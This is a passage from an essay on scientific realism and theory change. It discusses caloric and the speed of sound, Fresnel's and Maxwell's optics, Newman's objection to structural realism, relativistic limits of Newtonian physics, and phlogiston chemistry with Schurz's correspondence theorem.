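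On this criterion, the caloric fluid gets no credit for the predicted speed of sound. Laplace's account of latent caloric entails that compression warms air, but the calculation needs only that warming and the fact that heat has no time to escape. It therefore doesn't matter that nobody had a better explanation of the warming, which answers Chang's objection as far as the prediction is concerned. However, the weaker assumption that compression warms air does not explain why it does. A philosopher who counts explanations among a theory's successes can still credit caloric with some of them.

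Other cases are harder for selective realists. Vickers's *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* discusses Arnold Sommerfeld's 1916 formula for the fine structure of hydrogen's energy levels. Sommerfeld derived it by assuming that electrons follow elliptical orbits, corrected for relativity. Electrons have no such orbits, yet Paul Dirac's quantum theory gave exactly the same formula in 1928. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites Dana Tulodziecki, who argued in 2021 that the repaired criterion cannot handle the miasma theory of disease. Many nineteenth-century doctors believed that decaying matter gave off a bad air that caused epidemics. One of them, William Farr, found that the death rate in London's 1849 cholera epidemic fell steadily with height above the Thames, as expected if the river gave off bad air. A selective realist could reply that Farr needed only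 the assumption that something harmful was more common near the river. But that assumption keeps almost nothing of the miasma theory, and it fits contaminated water just as well.

### Choosing the working parts in hindsight

Kyle Stanford's objection applies to any such criterion. Realists find that the parts of an old theory that produced its successes are also the parts that were true, but Stanford argues that they use today's theory to judge both. They call a part true because it survives in current science, and they credit it with the success for the same reason. The two judgements would then agree even if success had nothing to do with truth.

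Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, demands a criterion for identifying the assumptions behind a theory's success that scientists could have applied at the time. Psillos had argued that they did apply one, since Lavoisier and Laplace treated the material fluid of heat as speculative and trusted the claims their predictions depended on. Stanford finds the opposite in their writings and those of other scientists. Lavoisier wrote that one can hardly think about heat without admitting a special fluid. Maxwell insisted that energy travelling between two bodies must meanwhile exist in some material medium, yet physicists later dropped the medium and kept his equations. Weismann was equally sure of his mistaken account of how cells differentiate.

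Laplace's work on sound is further evidence against Psillos. In 1821 he adopted a new theory of caloric that made the predicted speed of sound too high. According to Finn, he responded by supposing that some heat escapes during each vibration, then reversed himself a year later. So he temporarily gave up the assumption that no heat escapes, which later physicists kept, to save a version of the now-abandoned caloric theory.

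Psillos later replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that one can find the source of a theory's success without knowing what will replace it. His example is Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. Astronomers using Newton's theory attributed 531 arc-seconds of this shift per century to the pull of the other planets (an arc-second is 1/3600 of a degree), which left about 43 unexplained. Einstein accepted the figure of 531. He could tell without general relativity that it came from Newton's law of attraction and the planets' effects on one another, so he required his own theory to yield that law as a limiting case.

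The example shows that hindsight does not always explain why the two judgements agree. It doesn't show that scientists can usually make the first judgement correctly, and the cases of Maxwell and Weismann suggest that they often cannot. It also concerns a law more than a concept. The calculation for Mercury depends on how much the planets accelerate towards one another, not on whether a force or curved space-time is responsible. Einstein could therefore know that the law had to survive, at least approximately, without knowing whether the concept of gravitational force would. And since he built his theory to recover the law, the law survived partly because of a deliberate policy, as Putnam said of such cases.

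Defenders of the repaired criterion concede much of this. Alai thinks nobody can tell in advance which assumptions are essential. According to *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science*, scientists learn that an assumption was inessential only when later research shows it to be false, so although some of our present beliefs are completely true, we do not know which. Vickers replies that a realist can answer a historical challenge by showing that a particular false assumption deserved no belief, without saying which assumptions do deserve belief. That is a fair defence of realism, but it is little help to someone who wants to know which current concepts will last.

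### What is left of the concept

In these examples, the surviving assumption is weaker and more abstract than the one scientists held. Laplace believed that compression releases a hidden fluid, but only a claim about how fast heat escapes survived. Bohr's set of permitted energies survived without his orbits. These surviving assumptions support convergence on relations more than on kinds or explicit concepts.

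Some of this durability is a matter of logic. If H entails a weaker assumption, the weaker one is true whenever H is, and it may be true even when H is false. Anyone who replaces each old assumption with the weakest one that would have served will find more continuity than there was in scientists' actual beliefs. A surviving assumption is stronger evidence for convergence the more it rules out. Bohr's energy levels rule out a great deal, since classical physics allowed an electron any energy, while "something harmful near the river" rules out very little.

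The speed of sound is stronger evidence than that, because supporters of rival theories accepted the same assumption. Laplace thought that heat was a fluid and Joule that it was motion, but they agreed that sound travels too fast for the heat of compression to escape. This assumption went beyond what had been observed, since nobody had measured the temperature inside a sound wave, and critics were still calling it improbable in the 1830s.

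The concept of a planet changed, but keeping the word hid the change. Myrvold (2019) argues in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this* that dropping a word can also hide a continuity between theories. He asks what we would now say about caloric and the ether if physicists had kept both terms. We might well say that Laplace was right about caloric in sound waves but wrong to think it was a substance.

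It is also unclear where the weakening should stop. Vickers allows that an assumption even weaker than Bohr's energy levels might be enough for the helium prediction. If assumptions can always be weakened further, only a theory's mathematical structure will deserve belief, and selective realism will turn into structural realism.

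## Structural realism: equations that survive a change of theory

Structural realism is the view that theories correctly describe how things are related, but not what those things are, and that only the relations survive when a theory is replaced. Its standard example is the change from Augustin Fresnel's theory of light to James Clerk Maxwell's. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration of the ether, which he treated as an elastic solid. Physicists later dropped the mechanical ether from Maxwell's theory and understood light as a wave in the electromagnetic field. Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived the change unaltered.

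### Light at a glass surface

In 1823 Fresnel worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. He split the incoming vibration into two components, one lying in the plane that contains the ray and the perpendicular to the surface, and the other at right angles to that plane. For each component he found the ratio of the reflected amplitude to the incoming one:

in the plane: R/I = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

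across the plane: R′/I′ = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

I and R are the incoming and reflected amplitudes of the first component, and I′ and R′ are those of the other. An amplitude is the greatest size of a vibration, and the brightness of the light is proportional to the square of the amplitude. The angle i lies between the incoming ray and the perpendicular, and r is the corresponding angle inside the glass. They obey Snell's law, sin i = n sin r, where n is the refractive index of the glass. The minus sign means that the vibration reverses direction on reflection.

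Suppose light strikes glass with an index of 1.5 almost head-on. Both angles are then tiny, i is 1.5 times r, and each ratio has a size of (1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1) = 0.2. Squaring this gives 0.04, so the surface reflects 4% of the light. At an angle of 56.3 degrees, i and r add up to 90 degrees and tan(i + r) becomes infinite. The glass then reflects none of the component in the plane, but it still reflects about 15% of the other.

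Hendrik Lorentz derived the same equations from Maxwell's theory in his doctoral thesis of 1875, but most of the symbols now stood for different quantities.

| In the equations | Fresnel's theory | Maxwell's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Greatest speed of the ether's particles | Greatest strength of the electric field |
| Difference between glass and air | The ether is denser in glass | A field of a given strength stores more energy in glass |
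| Same in glass and air | Stiffness of the ether | Response to magnetic fields |

Fresnel's equations suit the electromagnetic field better than they suit an elastic solid. For vibrations in the plane of incidence, Fresnel required the ether's motion along the surface to match on both sides, but he ignored its motion towards and away from the surface, which doesn't match. In a real solid, the two sides would separate or overlap. An electric field does jump in this way where it crosses into glass.

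Maxwell based his theory mainly on electrical and magnetic experiments, not on measurements of reflected light. He knew Fresnel's work and agreed that light was a transverse wave, so the two theories were not fully independent. Even so, the agreement between them is better evidence than it would be if Maxwell had designed his theory to give Fresnel's equations.

### Poincaré, Boltzmann and Worrall

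At a physics congress in Paris in 1900, Henri Poincaré used this case to answer talk of a "bankruptcy of science". He argued that the equations express relations, and that the relations are real if the equations remain true. Physicists now called electric current what they had once called motion, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded such names as "images substituted for the real objects which nature will eternally hide from us". Pierre Duhem similarly thought that later theories usually keep an earlier theory's classification of experimental laws and discard its account of hidden causes.

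Poincaré took another example from thermodynamics. Sadi Carnot, who believed in caloric, argued in 1824 that a heat engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it works. Rudolf Clausius gave up caloric and held that an engine turns some of its heat into work, but he kept Carnot's result, which became part of the second law of thermodynamics.

Ludwig Boltzmann replied that if the history of science is a reason to distrust hypotheses about atoms, it is also a reason to distrust any equation that might be replaced. An example from astronomy supports him. In the eighteenth century Johann Titius noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, roughly fit the formula 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^k, with k equal to 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. The formula put the next planet beyond Saturn at 19.6, and Uranus, discovered in 1781, turned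 out to be at 19.2. But it put the one after that at 38.8, while Neptune is at 30.1, and astronomers no longer treat the formula as a law.

Boltzmann was also right about atoms. After Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, even Poincaré accepted that atoms exist. In that case scientists kept a kind of object, the atom, as well as a set of relations.

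John Worrall revived Poincaré's position in 1989. He wanted to respect both the argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true and the argument that current theories may be abandoned, as successful ones have been before. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), he wrote of the change from Fresnel to Maxwell that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". He thought that more than correct predictions had survived, but not Fresnel's full account of what light is.

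Votsis, in *Structural Realism*, states the two underlying inferences: the survival of a theory's structural claims implies that they are approximately true, and the loss of its other claims implies that those are approximately false. The first inference is weaker, because scientists might keep equations for convenience. Stemeroff (2022) cites Stathis Psillos's warning that the retention of structure could be merely "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Convenience is a poor explanation of the optical case, because Lorentz derived Fresnel's equations from different principles instead of just carrying them over.

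### Whether there is anything besides structure

In 1998 the philosopher James Ladyman distinguished two views that Worrall's paper had not separated. Epistemic structural realism, a view about knowledge, allows that light has a nature but holds that we can learn from science only how light is related to other things. Ontic structural realism, a view about what exists, holds that relations are at least as fundamental as the objects that stand in them. In the eliminative version, which Steven French defends, there are no individual objects.

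Ladyman objected that the epistemic view doesn't solve the original problem. If Fresnel's theory was about an ether, it doesn't help much to say that he knew only the ether's relations, because there was no ether to have them.

The usual objection to the eliminative version, which Anjan Chakravartty has argued for, is that nobody can coherently believe in relations without also believing that some things are related. One reply is that the things in a relation always turn out, on closer analysis, to be structures of further relations, with no bottom level. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam prefer a moderate version in which objects exist but have no properties apart from their relations to one another.

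The strongest support for these views comes from quantum mechanics. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which their spins are opposite in every direction, although neither has a definite spin of its own in any direction. The relation between the spins is definite, but it does not follow from the properties of each electron taken separately. Historical evidence cannot show whether the epistemic or the ontic view is correct, because both imply that past scientists got the same surviving equations right.

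Epistemic and ontic structural realists differ over what would count as complete agreement between investigators. Suppose two civilisations accept the same equations for light, but one believes in an ether and the other in a field. On the epistemic view, they still disagree about something real, although perhaps neither can find out who is right. Ontic structural realists, who think that only structure exists, would say the two civilisations already agree about everything there is to know about light.

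### Newman's objection

Many structural realists have used a device of Frank Ramsey's to state exactly what a theory's structure is. Write the theory as a single sentence,

Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ),

where the O's are terms for observable things and the T's are theoretical terms. Then replace each theoretical term with a variable and say that something fits it:

∃t₁ … ∃tₘ Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ).

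A theory's Ramsey sentence has the same observable consequences as the theory. It also asserts that certain unobservable properties and relations exist, but it identifies them only by their place in the pattern of relations the theory describes.

The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that such a claim has very little content. Suppose, for example, that a world contains three objects, a, b and c, and that a theory of it has one theoretical term, "outranks". According to the theory, outranking puts the objects in a single line, and only the lowest-ranking object glows. We observe that c glows and a and b do not. The theory's Ramsey sentence is "There is some relation that puts the objects in a single line, in which only the last one glows."

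In standard logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs. Three objects a, b and c form nine ordered pairs, counting the pairing of each object with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations among them. Six of these put the objects in a line, and two of the six put c last. One of those two is the set of pairs (a, b), (a, c) and (b, c). That set exists whatever the objects are, and whether or not any of them outranks another. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true whenever exactly one object glows. It could be false only if the observation was mistaken or the theory required the wrong number of objects, such as a line of four.

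William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that the problem is general. If a theory is consistent, all its observable consequences are true, and the world contains the right number of things, then its Ramsey sentence is also true. They concluded that "only cardinality questions are open to discovery". This would mean that theories that converge on the same relations agree only about their predictions and the number of objects.

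Worrall and Elie Zahar concede most of what an empiricist wants by accepting that a Ramsey sentence expresses only a theory's empirical content. But they argue that this content, properly understood, is enough for a kind of realism.

Other philosophers, including Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, keep terms such as "extended" and "larger than" fixed instead of turning them into variables, because these terms apply to observable and unobservable things alike. If the toy theory said that each object outranks every smaller one, and a, b and c were all of different sizes, only one of the six orderings would fit, and the theory could be wrong about it. Demopoulos answered that the content of the remaining variables is still trivial.

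Melia and Saatsi also suggest counting only natural or causal relations, which excludes arbitrary sets of pairs. Ladyman and Don Ross likewise deny that a relation is just a set of pairs, because the relations they believe in include facts about what would happen if things were different. Either restriction blocks Newman's argument, but each requires investigators to know which relations are causes or laws, and that is knowledge of more than form. This contradicts the claim that we know only structure. It is consistent with a more modest structural realism, which seems the better position anyway.

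Fresnel's equations always had some physical content. Physicists can measure the angles and the brightness, and in both theories the amplitude belongs to whatever carries the light's energy. But these links to observation make the equations more like ordinary predictions. Beyond the brightness figures, the equations imply that light is a transverse vibration with two components, each of which can reverse on reflection. That is substantial agreement between the theories, though it doesn't settle what vibrates.

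### Equations that survive as approximations

Worrall called the optical case "unrepresentative", a little-known remark that *On Structuralism's Multiple Paths through Spacetime Theories* highlights. He thought that the old equations more often contradict the new ones and reappear only as a limiting case, and he gave Newton and Einstein as his example.

Momentum shows the pattern in its simplest form. In Newton's mechanics a body of mass m moving at speed v has momentum mv. In special relativity its momentum is

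p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²) = mv (1 + v²/2c² + 3v⁴/8c⁴ + …),

where c is the speed of light. When v is much smaller than c, every term in the bracket after the 1 is tiny, and Newton's formula is nearly right.

| Speed | Newton's momentum is too low by |
|---|---|
| A car at 30 metres per second | 5 parts in 10¹⁵ |
| The Parker Solar Probe at 192 kilometres per second | 2 parts in 10 million |
| Half the speed of light | 13% |
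| 99% of the speed of light | 86% |

The case of mass is less clear. Older textbooks said that a body's mass grows with its speed, which suggested that Einstein had changed the concept completely. Physicists now usually use the word only for the quantity m, which does not change with speed. In this usage, Newton's and Einstein's formulas contain the same m.

But Newton's mass was also an amount of matter, so the mass of a whole was the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity it generally is not. A helium nucleus has about 0.75% less mass than two separate protons and two separate neutrons, because energy is released when they combine. So one part of the old concept survived exactly, while the additivity of mass survived only as an approximation. *From Mass to Energy-Momentum* (2026) compares mass with the gene and treats this kind of change as a generalisation by family resemblance,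 in which the old and new concepts share overlapping similarities but no single definition.

Textbooks often obtain Newtonian mechanics as a numerical limit of special relativity by letting the speed of light, c, go to infinity, but *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) objects that c is constant in our world. The physical condition is that speeds are small compared with c, and even that isn't always enough. Someone walking at one metre per second towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, and someone standing still beside them disagree by about three days over what is happening there now, whereas in Newton's physics all observers agree on which events are simultaneous.

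### Gravitation and singular limits

For gravitation the limit is harder to state. Newton's theory has a gravitational potential φ, whose slope gives the force on a body, and which depends on the density of matter ρ through Poisson's equation:

∇²φ = 4πGρ.

G is the gravitational constant, and ∇² measures how φ at a point differs from its average nearby. General relativity gives the same equation, to a good approximation, at large distances from a single, unchanging mass. But φ now describes a small departure from flat space-time, which, among other effects, makes clocks run at different rates in different places. At the Earth's surface φ/c² is about −7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a clock there loses about 22 milliseconds a year compared with one far away. As with Fresnel's amplitudes, physicists kept the quantity's place in the equation but changed their account of what it measures.

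Fletcher (2019), in *On the reduction of general relativity to Newtonian gravitation*, points out that results like these cover only a small fragment of relativity and don't show how whole relativistic space-times are related to Newtonian ones. To show that, physicists first have to reformulate Newton's theory. In Élie Cartan's version from the 1920s, gravity is already a curvature of space-time rather than a force, as in Einstein's theory. Jürgen Ehlers later put both theories into a single framework. Oliynyk and Schmidt (2009), in *Existence of families of spacetimes with a Newtonian limit*, explain that this framework contains a parameter λ that corresponds to 1/c². The framework is equivalent to general relativity when λ is positive and becomes Newtonian gravity when λ is zero.

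Critics of smooth limits find this suspicious. Newton knew nothing of curved space-time, so physicists are recovering a theory that they rebuilt to resemble Einstein's. The geometry also changes abruptly at λ = 0, where relativity's single measure of intervals in space and time splits into one for time and one for space. And Cartan's curvature does not determine a unique Newtonian force, so the limit alone does not recover the old force.

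*Would Two Dimensions be World Enough for Spacetime?* (2017) notes that although certain sequences of four-dimensional relativistic space-times converge to Newtonian ones, it doesn't follow that every relativistic space-time has a unique Newtonian counterpart. With one dimension of space and one of time, the same limit doesn't exist.

The philosopher Robert Batterman, in *The Devil in the Details* (2002), made a more general case using singular limits, where behaviour near the limit differs in kind from behaviour at it. For example, the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has two solutions when ε = 0.01, about 0.99 and −101. As ε shrinks to 0, the first solution approaches 1 and the second goes to minus infinity, so the equation has only one solution at ε = 0.

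If light consisted of rays, a rainbow would be infinitely bright along one line. Wave theory predicts a finite peak with fainter bands beside it, and as the wavelength shrinks, the peak grows without bound and the bands crowd together. Batterman argued that explaining the bands requires concepts from both theories, because the position of the bands depends on where the rays would have met. Gordon Belot replied that the mathematics of waves already contains everything the explanation uses. Either way, a concept from the supposedly superseded ray theory is still useful for understanding waves.

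None of this refutes the numerical agreement. Fletcher himself argues that general relativity does reduce to Newtonian gravitation, if one specifies which measurements must agree. Demanding agreement on more of them makes convergence harder, and the theories alone don't determine the right list. But once someone has chosen a list and a tolerance, whether a given family of space-times meets them is a mathematical fact. *The Geometry of Reduction* (2018) reaches a compatible conclusion, that limits are only a means to reduction, which aims to show that the new theory can account for the real behaviour that the old one described well.

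The critics are right about concepts, though, because two theories can share equations and still differ in ontology. *Editorial Note to: On the Newtonian Limit of Einstein's Theory of Gravitation* (2019) gives the example of a universe filled evenly with expanding dust. Newton's and Einstein's theories describe it with the same equations and the same solutions, but in Einstein's theory space itself expands, while in Newton's the dust moves outwards through a fixed space.

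Some agreement in the limit is also unavoidable. If two formulas each match a set of measurements to within 1%, they can differ from each other by at most about 2% on those measurements. Any successful replacement for Newton's theory would therefore have had to reproduce his numbers wherever astronomers had checked them. Matching numbers alone support only the weakest claim about convergence, that the theories agree in their predictions. The survival of an explanation is stronger evidence. Newton argued that the Moon always keeps the same face towards the Earth because the Earth pulls unequally on its near and far sides. Physicists still give essentially that explanation, including its implications for what would happen if the Moon were farther away.

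### Physics and the less mathematical sciences

According to Hartmann, Heinz Post drew on three centuries of physics and chemistry to defend the General Correspondence Principle, which requires an acceptable new theory to explain the well-confirmed part of its predecessor. Physicists still apply a similar principle. *Modified Newtonian dynamics*, or MOND, changes the law of gravity or motion to explain how galaxies rotate without invoking dark matter. *Limiting Reduction and Modified Gravity* (2025) concludes that MOND theories are not yet justified, partly because they don't stand in the right relation to the theories they are supposed to reduce to.

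Like the policy Putnam described, this rule accounts for some of the continuity in the record. But the rule cannot guarantee that any theory will satisfy it, and MOND's difficulties show how hard that is. General relativity satisfied the rule and also made new predictions that proved correct, which is some evidence that the relations it preserved were not merely convenient.

Optics is therefore unusual in how exactly its equations survived. Nearly all the structural continuities that philosophers cite come from physics, which has unusually many equations to keep. In other sciences, even a formula that fits the data well may have no successor. William Farr proposed that a district's death rate from cholera was inversely proportional to the sum of its height above the Thames and a constant, and his formula closely fitted the figures for 1849. Epidemiologists kept the observation that low-lying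 districts had suffered more, but they explained it by the water supply and did not keep the formula as a law.

When geologists came to accept that continents move, they had no equation for fixed continents that the new theory could recover as a limit. They mostly kept descriptions, such as the order of rock layers and the fossils in them. Structural realists could call that order a structure, but if they count any surviving pattern, no change of theory could be evidence against their view. Rivat suggests that even in physics, structural realists would benefit from an account of how equations come to represent their targets and why some equations are likely to last.

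But relations can persist without equations. Eighteenth-century chemists classified burning, breathing and the rusting of metals as the same kind of process. Gerhard Schurz uses their work to illustrate a theorem about what successive theories must share.

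## Phlogiston: a rejected substance and the relations that outlived it

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning, breathing and rusting as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Johann Becher developed an early version of the theory in the late seventeenth century, and Georg Ernst Stahl coined the name from a Greek word for "combustible". Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory began to replace it in the 1780s, and chemists now agree that phlogiston does not exist. The theory is on Laudan's list, but some of what chemists said about phlogiston turned out to be right.

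### What phlogiston explained

According to the theory, a log burns down to a little ash because its phlogiston escapes as flame. Charcoal leaves almost no ash, so chemists thought it must be very rich in phlogiston. Most metals turn to a dull powder when heated in air. Chemists called this process calcination and the powder a calx (today it is a metal oxide). They took the calx to be simpler than the metal, which they thought was calx combined with phlogiston. In their view, heating a calx with charcoal put the phlogiston back and restored the metal, which explained how smelters get iron from ore. The theory also explained why metals resemble one another more than their calxes do, since it held that all metals contain phlogiston.

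Joseph Priestley extended the theory to gases. A flame in a closed vessel often dies before the fuel runs out, and he thought this was because the air could hold no more phlogiston. In 1774 he heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas that was four to five times better than ordinary air by his test of air quality. He named the gas, now called oxygen, "dephlogisticated air" because air that had lost its phlogiston could absorb more of it. The geologist James Hutton applied the theory on a much larger scale. *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea* describes Hutton's cycle, in which plants take up phlogiston as a kind of fixed sunlight and some of it ends up underground as coal.

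In 1783 Priestley believed that inflammable air, our hydrogen, was phlogiston itself, so a calx heated in it should absorb the gas and become metal. He used a large burning lens to heat lead calx in a vessel of inflammable air that stood over water. Lead formed and the gas disappeared. But by Vickers's criterion, this successful prediction does not support belief in phlogiston. To make it, Priestley needed to assume only that inflammable air acts on a calx as charcoal does, and modern chemists agree that both turn metal oxides into metals.

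The theory's best-known difficulty was weight. If calcination removes something from a metal, the calx should weigh less, but 100 grams of zinc produce about 124 grams. Stahl seems not to have worried about this, probably because he gave phlogiston no weight of its own, according to a reference article from EBSCO. A few chemists gave it negative weight. Others more reasonably proposed that a metal takes up something from the air while it loses phlogiston. In Henry Cavendish's 1784 version, the metal takes up water. He held that inflammable air is water with extra phlogiston and that dephlogisticated air is water deprived of it, so when a metal calcines, its phlogiston turns dephlogisticated air into water, which stays in the calx and makes it heavier.

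### What Lavoisier changed

Lavoisier learned in 1772 that metals gain weight when calcined. At first he tried to keep phlogiston in his explanation. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) describes three sealed notes that Lavoisier left with the French Academy. In one, he wrote that burning phosphorus absorbs air while releasing phlogiston. He eventually concluded that a burning substance combines with oxygen and releases no phlogiston. This reversed the old classification, making metals simple substances and calxes compounds.

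Priestley's experiment with lead calx was a problem for Lavoisier until he could explain where the inflammable air had gone. Cavendish had obtained water by exploding inflammable air with dephlogisticated air. From this, Lavoisier inferred that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen in Priestley's experiment had combined with oxygen from the calx. Priestley had not noticed any new water because his vessel already stood over water. When he repeated the experiment over mercury, he found water.

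In a public demonstration in 1785, Lavoisier passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel full of iron filings. The iron took up the oxygen, and hydrogen came out at the other end. He reported that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen. The modern figures are about 0.888 and 0.112, so his were correct to only one decimal place.

Chemists later dropped two central parts of Lavoisier's own theory. Chang complains in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that historians tend to play them down.

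- **Acidity.** Lavoisier thought that oxygen made substances acidic and named it "acid-former". Nobody could extract oxygen from muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, but he expected better techniques to succeed. Humphry Davy later argued that it contains only hydrogen and chlorine.
- **Caloric.** Lavoisier attributed the heat of a fire to caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, which oxygen gas released as it combined with the fuel. But gunpowder burns without any oxygen gas, using oxygen from one of its solid ingredients. Burning charcoal also gives off heat although its product is itself a gas, which should have kept its caloric.

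### Three reactions in both theories

*Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames* (Schurz and Votsis, 2014) describes the same reactions in the terms of the phlogiston theory and of the oxygen theory. The table shows three of these reactions, using the modern form of the oxygen theory.

| Reaction | Phlogiston theory | Oxygen theory |
|---|---|---|
| A metal calcines in hot air | Metal (calx + phlogiston) → calx + phlogiston, which escapes into the air | Metal + oxygen → metal oxide |
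| A metal dissolves in acid | Metal (calx + phlogiston) + acid → salt (calx + acid) + phlogiston, as inflammable air | Metal + acid → salt + hydrogen |
| Charcoal restores a metal from its calx | Calx + charcoal (ash + phlogiston) → metal (calx + phlogiston) + ash | Metal oxide + carbon → metal + an oxide of carbon |

Schurz and Votsis represent both accounts with frames, which describe a concept by listing its attributes and their possible values. Their frame for a chemical reaction has places for the starting substances, the conditions, the products and any residue. They show that both theories fit this frame, which they count as support for structural realism. The support is weak because most of the entries are observable, and any two theories that described these experiments correctly would share them. The frame also includes a rule that the number of atoms of each element stays constant,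 which no phlogiston chemist could have stated in that form. A more significant similarity is that both theories treat calcining and dissolving in acid as one kind of process and the recovery of the metal as its reverse.

Modern chemists explain this grouping by electrons. When zinc calcines, each atom gives up two electrons to oxygen. When zinc dissolves in hydrochloric acid, each atom again gives up two electrons, this time to hydrogen ions. When carbon turns zinc oxide back into metal, each zinc ion gets two electrons back. The old terms therefore translate as follows:

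| Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|
| Dephlogistication | Giving electrons to a bonding partner |
| Phlogistication | Taking electrons back from the partner |
| Being rich in phlogiston | Being electropositive, or readily giving up electrons |
| Phlogiston | No counterpart |

In at least one case this translation makes the phlogiston theory look better than Lavoisier's. In 1774 Carl Wilhelm Scheele treated muriatic acid with a manganese ore and produced chlorine. He named the gas "dephlogisticated muriatic acid", because he thought the ore had removed phlogiston from the acid. Lavoisier's followers called it "oxygenated muriatic acid", but chlorine contains no oxygen. The ore takes electrons from the chlorine in the acid, so Scheele's name is correct if "phlogiston" is read as "electrons".

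Habashi (2006), in *Polemic history phlogiston theory electron chem equation gibbs energy*, proposed identifying phlogiston with the electron, which would complete the table. Woodstock, in *Polemic History Phlogiston Theory Electron Transfer Voltage*, instead identifies it with the energy available from the reaction, which is the number of electrons multiplied by the Faraday constant and the voltage. He replied to Habashi that reactions that transfer the same number of electrons involve very different amounts of this energy. For example, zinc gives two electrons per atom to either dissolved iron or dissolved copper, but under standard conditions the reaction with iron makes about 62 kilojoules per mole available and the reaction with copper about 212.

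Hydrogen doesn't fully fit either. It escapes when a metal dissolves in acid, as phlogiston was supposed to, but a metal calcining in dry air gives off no hydrogen. Phlogiston therefore has at least three partial counterparts (electrons, energy and hydrogen), and none does everything chemists expected phlogiston to do.

### Schurz's correspondence theorem

Schurz argues in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence* that such translations are not accidental. If an old theory and its successor both predict well in the same domain, then under certain conditions the expressions responsible for the old theory's success correspond to expressions in the new one.

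Suppose that chemists can test a metal in two ways. In test A₁ they heat it in air, and the result R₁ is that a calx forms. In test A₂ they put it in acid, and the result R₂ is that it gives off inflammable air. The old theory connects both results to one hidden property, φ, which here is being rich in phlogiston:

A₁ → (φ ↔ R₁)

A₂ → (φ ↔ R₂)

The first line means that a metal heated in air forms a calx exactly when it is rich in phlogiston. Together, the two lines let us predict the result of one test from the other. If a metal has formed a calx in air, it will give off inflammable air when put in acid, even if nobody has tried this with that metal before.

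The theorem has four conditions:

1. The theories share a vocabulary for describing the tests and their results, and there are at least two kinds of test.
2. The old theory connects a single expression φ to the result of every test, as above.
3. The new theory makes the same predictions from one test to another, and does so by means of a theoretical description of its own.
4. In neither theory does a substance's hidden nature determine which tests people perform on it.

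It follows that the new theory contains an expression φ* that applies to exactly the same things as φ wherever someone performs one of the tests:

A → (φ ↔ φ*),

where A means that the substance is undergoing any one of them. Here φ* is being electropositive.

The case of two tests shows how the proof works. By the third condition, the new theory has a description π that applies to every metal that forms a calx and implies that the metal will give off gas in acid. It also has a description μ that applies to every metal that fails to form a calx when heated and implies that the metal will give off no gas in acid. If a metal fitted both descriptions, it would have to both give off gas and not give off gas in acid, so the new theory would imply that nobody ever puts it in acid. The fourth condition rules this out. If a metal fitted neither description, it could neither form a calx nor fail to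 form one when heated, so the theory would imply that nobody ever heats it. The fourth condition rules that out too. Every metal therefore fits exactly one description, and π is the counterpart of φ.

### Whether the theorem is trivial

The two theories contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. To keep the result from being trivial, Schurz uses only the sentences that connect φ to the tests, which are consistent with the new theory. The theorem excludes Aristotle's physics, which had a separate cause for each kind of motion and so fails the second condition. Schurz finds no correspondence between it and Newton's physics. Explaining each event by a god's wish for that event also fails the second condition.

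But the third condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Once the new theory has a description that connects the two tests, that description is the counterpart, and the rest of the proof only shows that it behaves as a counterpart should. Schurz defends the condition by arguing that without some theory of a metal's hidden nature, nobody could infer from its reaction in air how it will react in acid. Yet a chemist who had tested twenty metals in both air and acid could notice a correlation and extend it to the next metal without any theory.

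The theorem also requires regularities without exceptions. Copper forms a calx in hot air but gives off no hydrogen in hydrochloric acid, so the example above works only for some metals, including zinc and iron. Metals are electropositive to different degrees, and the reaction with acid requires a higher degree than the reaction with air.

Even where a counterpart exists, it need not be very informative. *On the Unity and Continuity of Science* argues that purely formal structure makes continuity between theories "intolerably cheap", an objection to Worrall that resembles Newman's. A description such as "has whatever makes metals react in both tests" would also satisfy the theorem. The correspondence with electrons is more informative because electrons also explain batteries, electrolysis and much else unrelated to the two tests. Chemists had to discover this, since the theorem does not guarantee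 it.

Schurz distinguishes a concept's outer structure, which is its causal relations to observable results and to other concepts, from its inner structure, which is what the thing consists of. Phlogiston chemists were right about the outer structure of dephlogistication but wrong about the inner structure, since no special substance leaves the metal. A concept may not survive whole even if its outer structure does. For example, Schurz follows Hartry Field in saying that Newton's mass has two counterparts in relativity, rest mass and relativistic mass, which differ noticeably only at high speeds.

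If Schurz's argument is sound, it also applies to current science. If an ideal, approximately true theory that satisfies the conditions on a successor is possible in a language accessible to humans, then every current concept that produces successful predictions across several kinds of test has a counterpart in that theory. *Structural correspondence between theories and convergence to truth* goes on to define convergence by chains of such correspondences. The counterparts could still differ from our concepts as much as giving up electrons differs from releasing phlogiston.

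### Whether the old terms referred

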